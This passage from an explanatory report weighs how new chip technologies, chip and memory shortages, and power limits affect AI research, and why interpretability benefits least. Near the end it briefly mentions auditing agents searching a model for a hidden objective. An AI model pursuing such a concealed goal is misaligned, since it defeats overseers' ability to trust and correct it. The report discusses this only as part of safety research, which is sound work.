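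In 2023 researchers trained a network on an optical chip, but the chip had only four inputs. For now, optics is more useful for moving data between chips, which speeds up training because the chips spend less time waiting for each other. Optical links would save only the electricity used for communication.

### Reversible and superconducting logic

Ordinary logic wastes energy partly because it charges and discharges its circuits abruptly. A circuit with capacitance C and voltage V loses about ½CV² each time it charges. If its resistance is R and the voltage rises gradually over a much longer time t, the loss is only about

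(RC / t) × CV²

Reversible computing uses this effect. It recovers the charge and avoids erasing information, which lets it go below the energy limit that Landauer identified. Taking ten times as long cuts the energy loss tenfold, but the developer must also pay for the chip for ten times as long. At the same hourly cost for the hardware, the example trial's electricity bill would fall from $460 to $46, while the rest of its cost would rise from about $7,700 to $77,000. Reversible computing therefore makes sense only if chips are very cheap and power is very scarce. The startup Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some of the energy in simple circuits, but nobody has trained a large network with this method.

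Superconducting logic runs fast on very little energy, because its wires have no resistance to steady currents. It needs temperatures of around 4 kelvins (−269 °C), and removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of joules of electricity. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a small superconducting processor and estimated in 2020 that its logic would be about 80 times as efficient as ordinary logic, even with the cooling. The processor had just over 20,000 switching elements, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100. The main difficulty for AI is memory, since nobody can yet store billions of weights cheaply in superconducting circuits. A cold processor would have to fetch them from outside, which would use up much of the energy saved.

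### Cheaper chips and more efficient chips

Electricity accounts for $460 of the example trial's $8,200. If the other $7,740 falls in proportion to the price of chips, a tenfold improvement changes the number of trials as follows:

| New chip | Cost of one trial | Trials for the same money | Trials on the same power | Trials with the same number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs a tenth as much | $1,234 | 6.6 times | no change | no change |
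| Uses a tenth of the electricity | $7,786 | 1.05 times | 10 times | no change |
| Is ten times as fast at the same price and power | $820 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Chips at a tenth of the price would cut the cost of a trial by 85%, but a site with no spare power still couldn't run more trials. Chips that use a tenth of the electricity would cut the cost by only 5%, but the same site could run ten times as many trials if its owner could get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI's page on the site gives 1.112 million. Using the higher figure, a site of that size would need about 13.5 million more H100-equivalents to run ten times as many trials. These would cost about $350 billion at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, or about $150 billion at the GB300's lower price for the same computing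 power.

Making chips cheaper without making them more energy-efficient would also worsen a power shortage. A developer who spent the same money on trials would run 6.6 times as many and need 6.6 times as much electricity. Lower precision has been so valuable because it makes the same chip faster, which helps a developer who is short of money, power or chips.

### Whether chips or power are scarcer now

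The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest runs are therefore taking a growing share of the world's chips.

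Better chips account for less than half of the 2.5-fold growth. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so buyers must also have increased their spending about 1.7-fold each year. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed for each year's new chips has grown about 1.8-fold. The longer record is similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and reports that performance doubled every nine months while power needs doubled every year. At those rates, performance grows 16-fold in three years and power needs grow 8-fold. If present trends continue, computing will become ten times cheaper in about six years and ten times more energy-efficient in about seven.

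Chip factories can't keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) describes how the worst shortage moved from advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, to the high-bandwidth memory itself. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, so a technology that made the processor free but used the same memory would save at most a third of that cost and would not ease the shortage. Analog flash could ease it by holding weights outside high-bandwidth memory, but the three companies that make this memory also make flash.

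Processors may be the next shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating. They can still get more advanced logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers. If their use grows by 56% a year and total output by 7%, they will need all of that output in five to six years. This could happen sooner because newer AI chips each use more silicon, or later if factories expand faster than they have in the past.

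TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, has said much the same all year. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes its chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's most advanced processes and packaging were still in short supply in the third quarter. In October, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), TSMC sent a team to the United States to check and said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for its customers' finances, data-centre construction and the availability of power. It said supply would be even tighter in 2027.

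TSMC has an interest in saying this, and it did so while doubts about AI spending were pushing down the shares of Asian chip companies. But it also loses money if it builds factories for customers who can't power the chips.

Other evidence points to power and construction as limits. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an October industry forum named the grid, the speed of construction, immature technology and funding as limits alongside chips. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes projects held up by shortages of equipment and labour and by slow permits. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was finding powered buildings for its chips rather than finding chips.

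Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates. At 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure for Colossus 2 using the lower estimate of its capacity, those chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are ready to install, and nobody publishes how many are waiting for electricity. A large and growing stock of idle chips would be good evidence that power had become the tighter limit.

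For now, chips seem slightly scarcer than power worldwide, mainly because of the memory shortage. But power is scarcer for an American developer with a full site and a five-year wait for a grid connection, who would gain more from energy efficiency. Money limits the richest companies less than chips or power do. The largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, but they can still borrow.

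While chips are this scarce, a cheaper manufacturing process lowers their price only if it also lets factories make more of them. Otherwise buyers bid for the same number of chips, and the manufacturer keeps the saving as profit.

### Why the gain may not last

Suppose a company has enough research compute for 16 experiments as large as its latest frontier run. Chips ten times as fast at the same price and power would let it run 160. But if it also used them to train a frontier model with ten times as much compute, it would still have enough for only 16 experiments at the new scale. If this year's figures applied to one company, with frontier runs growing fivefold a year and research compute 2.5-fold, the number of experiments would fall from 16 to 8 after one year and 4 after two.

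Small trials would stay cheaper however large frontier models became. With chips ten times as fast, the 7-billion-parameter trial would cost $820 instead of $8,200, and $8,200 would pay for a trial with about 22 billion parameters. How much this speeds up research depends on how well results from small models predict results from large ones. A company could also keep its frontier models the same size and use all the extra computing power for experiments, but it would risk falling behind a rival that trained a larger model.

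New ways of making chips also take years to reach the factory. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, delivered prototypes of its extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and TSMC began mass production with the technology in 2019. ASML delivered the first machine of the next generation, called High-NA, in 2023. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call. A specialised digital chip can be ready much sooner because it uses existing manufacturing processes. Google designed its first TPU and had it working in data centres within 15 months.

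Even another factory for a familiar process takes time. On the same call, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan that should start mass production in the first half of 2028. AI may speed up chip design, but it can't do much to shorten the time it takes to pour concrete, install machines and find out why the first wafers have defects.

Analog chips for running language models might reach data centres around the end of the decade if the larger prototypes work. Optical processors will probably take longer, and reversible and superconducting chips longer still. These timelines are guesses. If a technology needs five years, METR's time horizon would double about 17 more times before it arrives, at the present pace. Whether or not that pace continues, the next few years of self-improvement will depend mostly on digital chips that companies have already designed.

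### Why interpretability comes last

New chips should loosen the compute limit first. Each generation does more calculations per dollar, per watt and per chip, so it helps almost every developer. Electricity comes second because the energy used per calculation is falling about as fast as the price. Each dollar spent on chips therefore still adds roughly the same demand for power, and total demand rises as budgets grow. The main exception is sites with a fixed power supply, where more efficient chips allow more computation.

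New chips would loosen the interpretability limit last, because faster computation doesn't reveal what a network's internal signals mean. Faster chips would make it cheaper to train sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's easily readable models. But a readable model would still cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model that a rival trained on the same chips.

More trials also produce more results to check. On the lower estimate of its capacity, Colossus 2 could run about 6,500 of the example trials a day. If 1% of them gave a result worth an hour of a researcher's time, eight people could check them all. Chips ten times as fast would raise that to about 80 people. The models would probably also be larger and so have more internal signals to explain.

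Cheap computing also makes automated checking more affordable, which is a good reason for optimism about some kinds of checks. When a developer tries 1,000 useless changes, luck alone makes the best one look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With ten times the compute, the developer could run each trial ten times and average the scores, which would cut the false gain to about 1.0. Using the same compute to try 10,000 changes once each would raise it to about 3.9. Cheap trials can therefore make results much more trustworthy if the developer uses them to repeat experiments rather than to try more ideas. But repeating a test can't correct a biased grader or a set of questions that happens to suit one model.

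Using faster chips to run more AI reviewers works less reliably, because the added copies may have the same blind spots. However, more attempts did help when Anthropic's agents searched a model for a hidden objective.

Cheap computing could help most if it were used for interpretability research. Anthropic's agents recovered most of the performance gap in its weak-to-strong experiment for $18,000, and similar projects might find better ways to interpret a network. Such a breakthrough could spread in weeks because it would need no new factory. But interpretability research lacks the clear score those agents had. Until researchers can measure whether an explanation of a network is correct, agents with more compute may just produce a larger number of plausible explanations.
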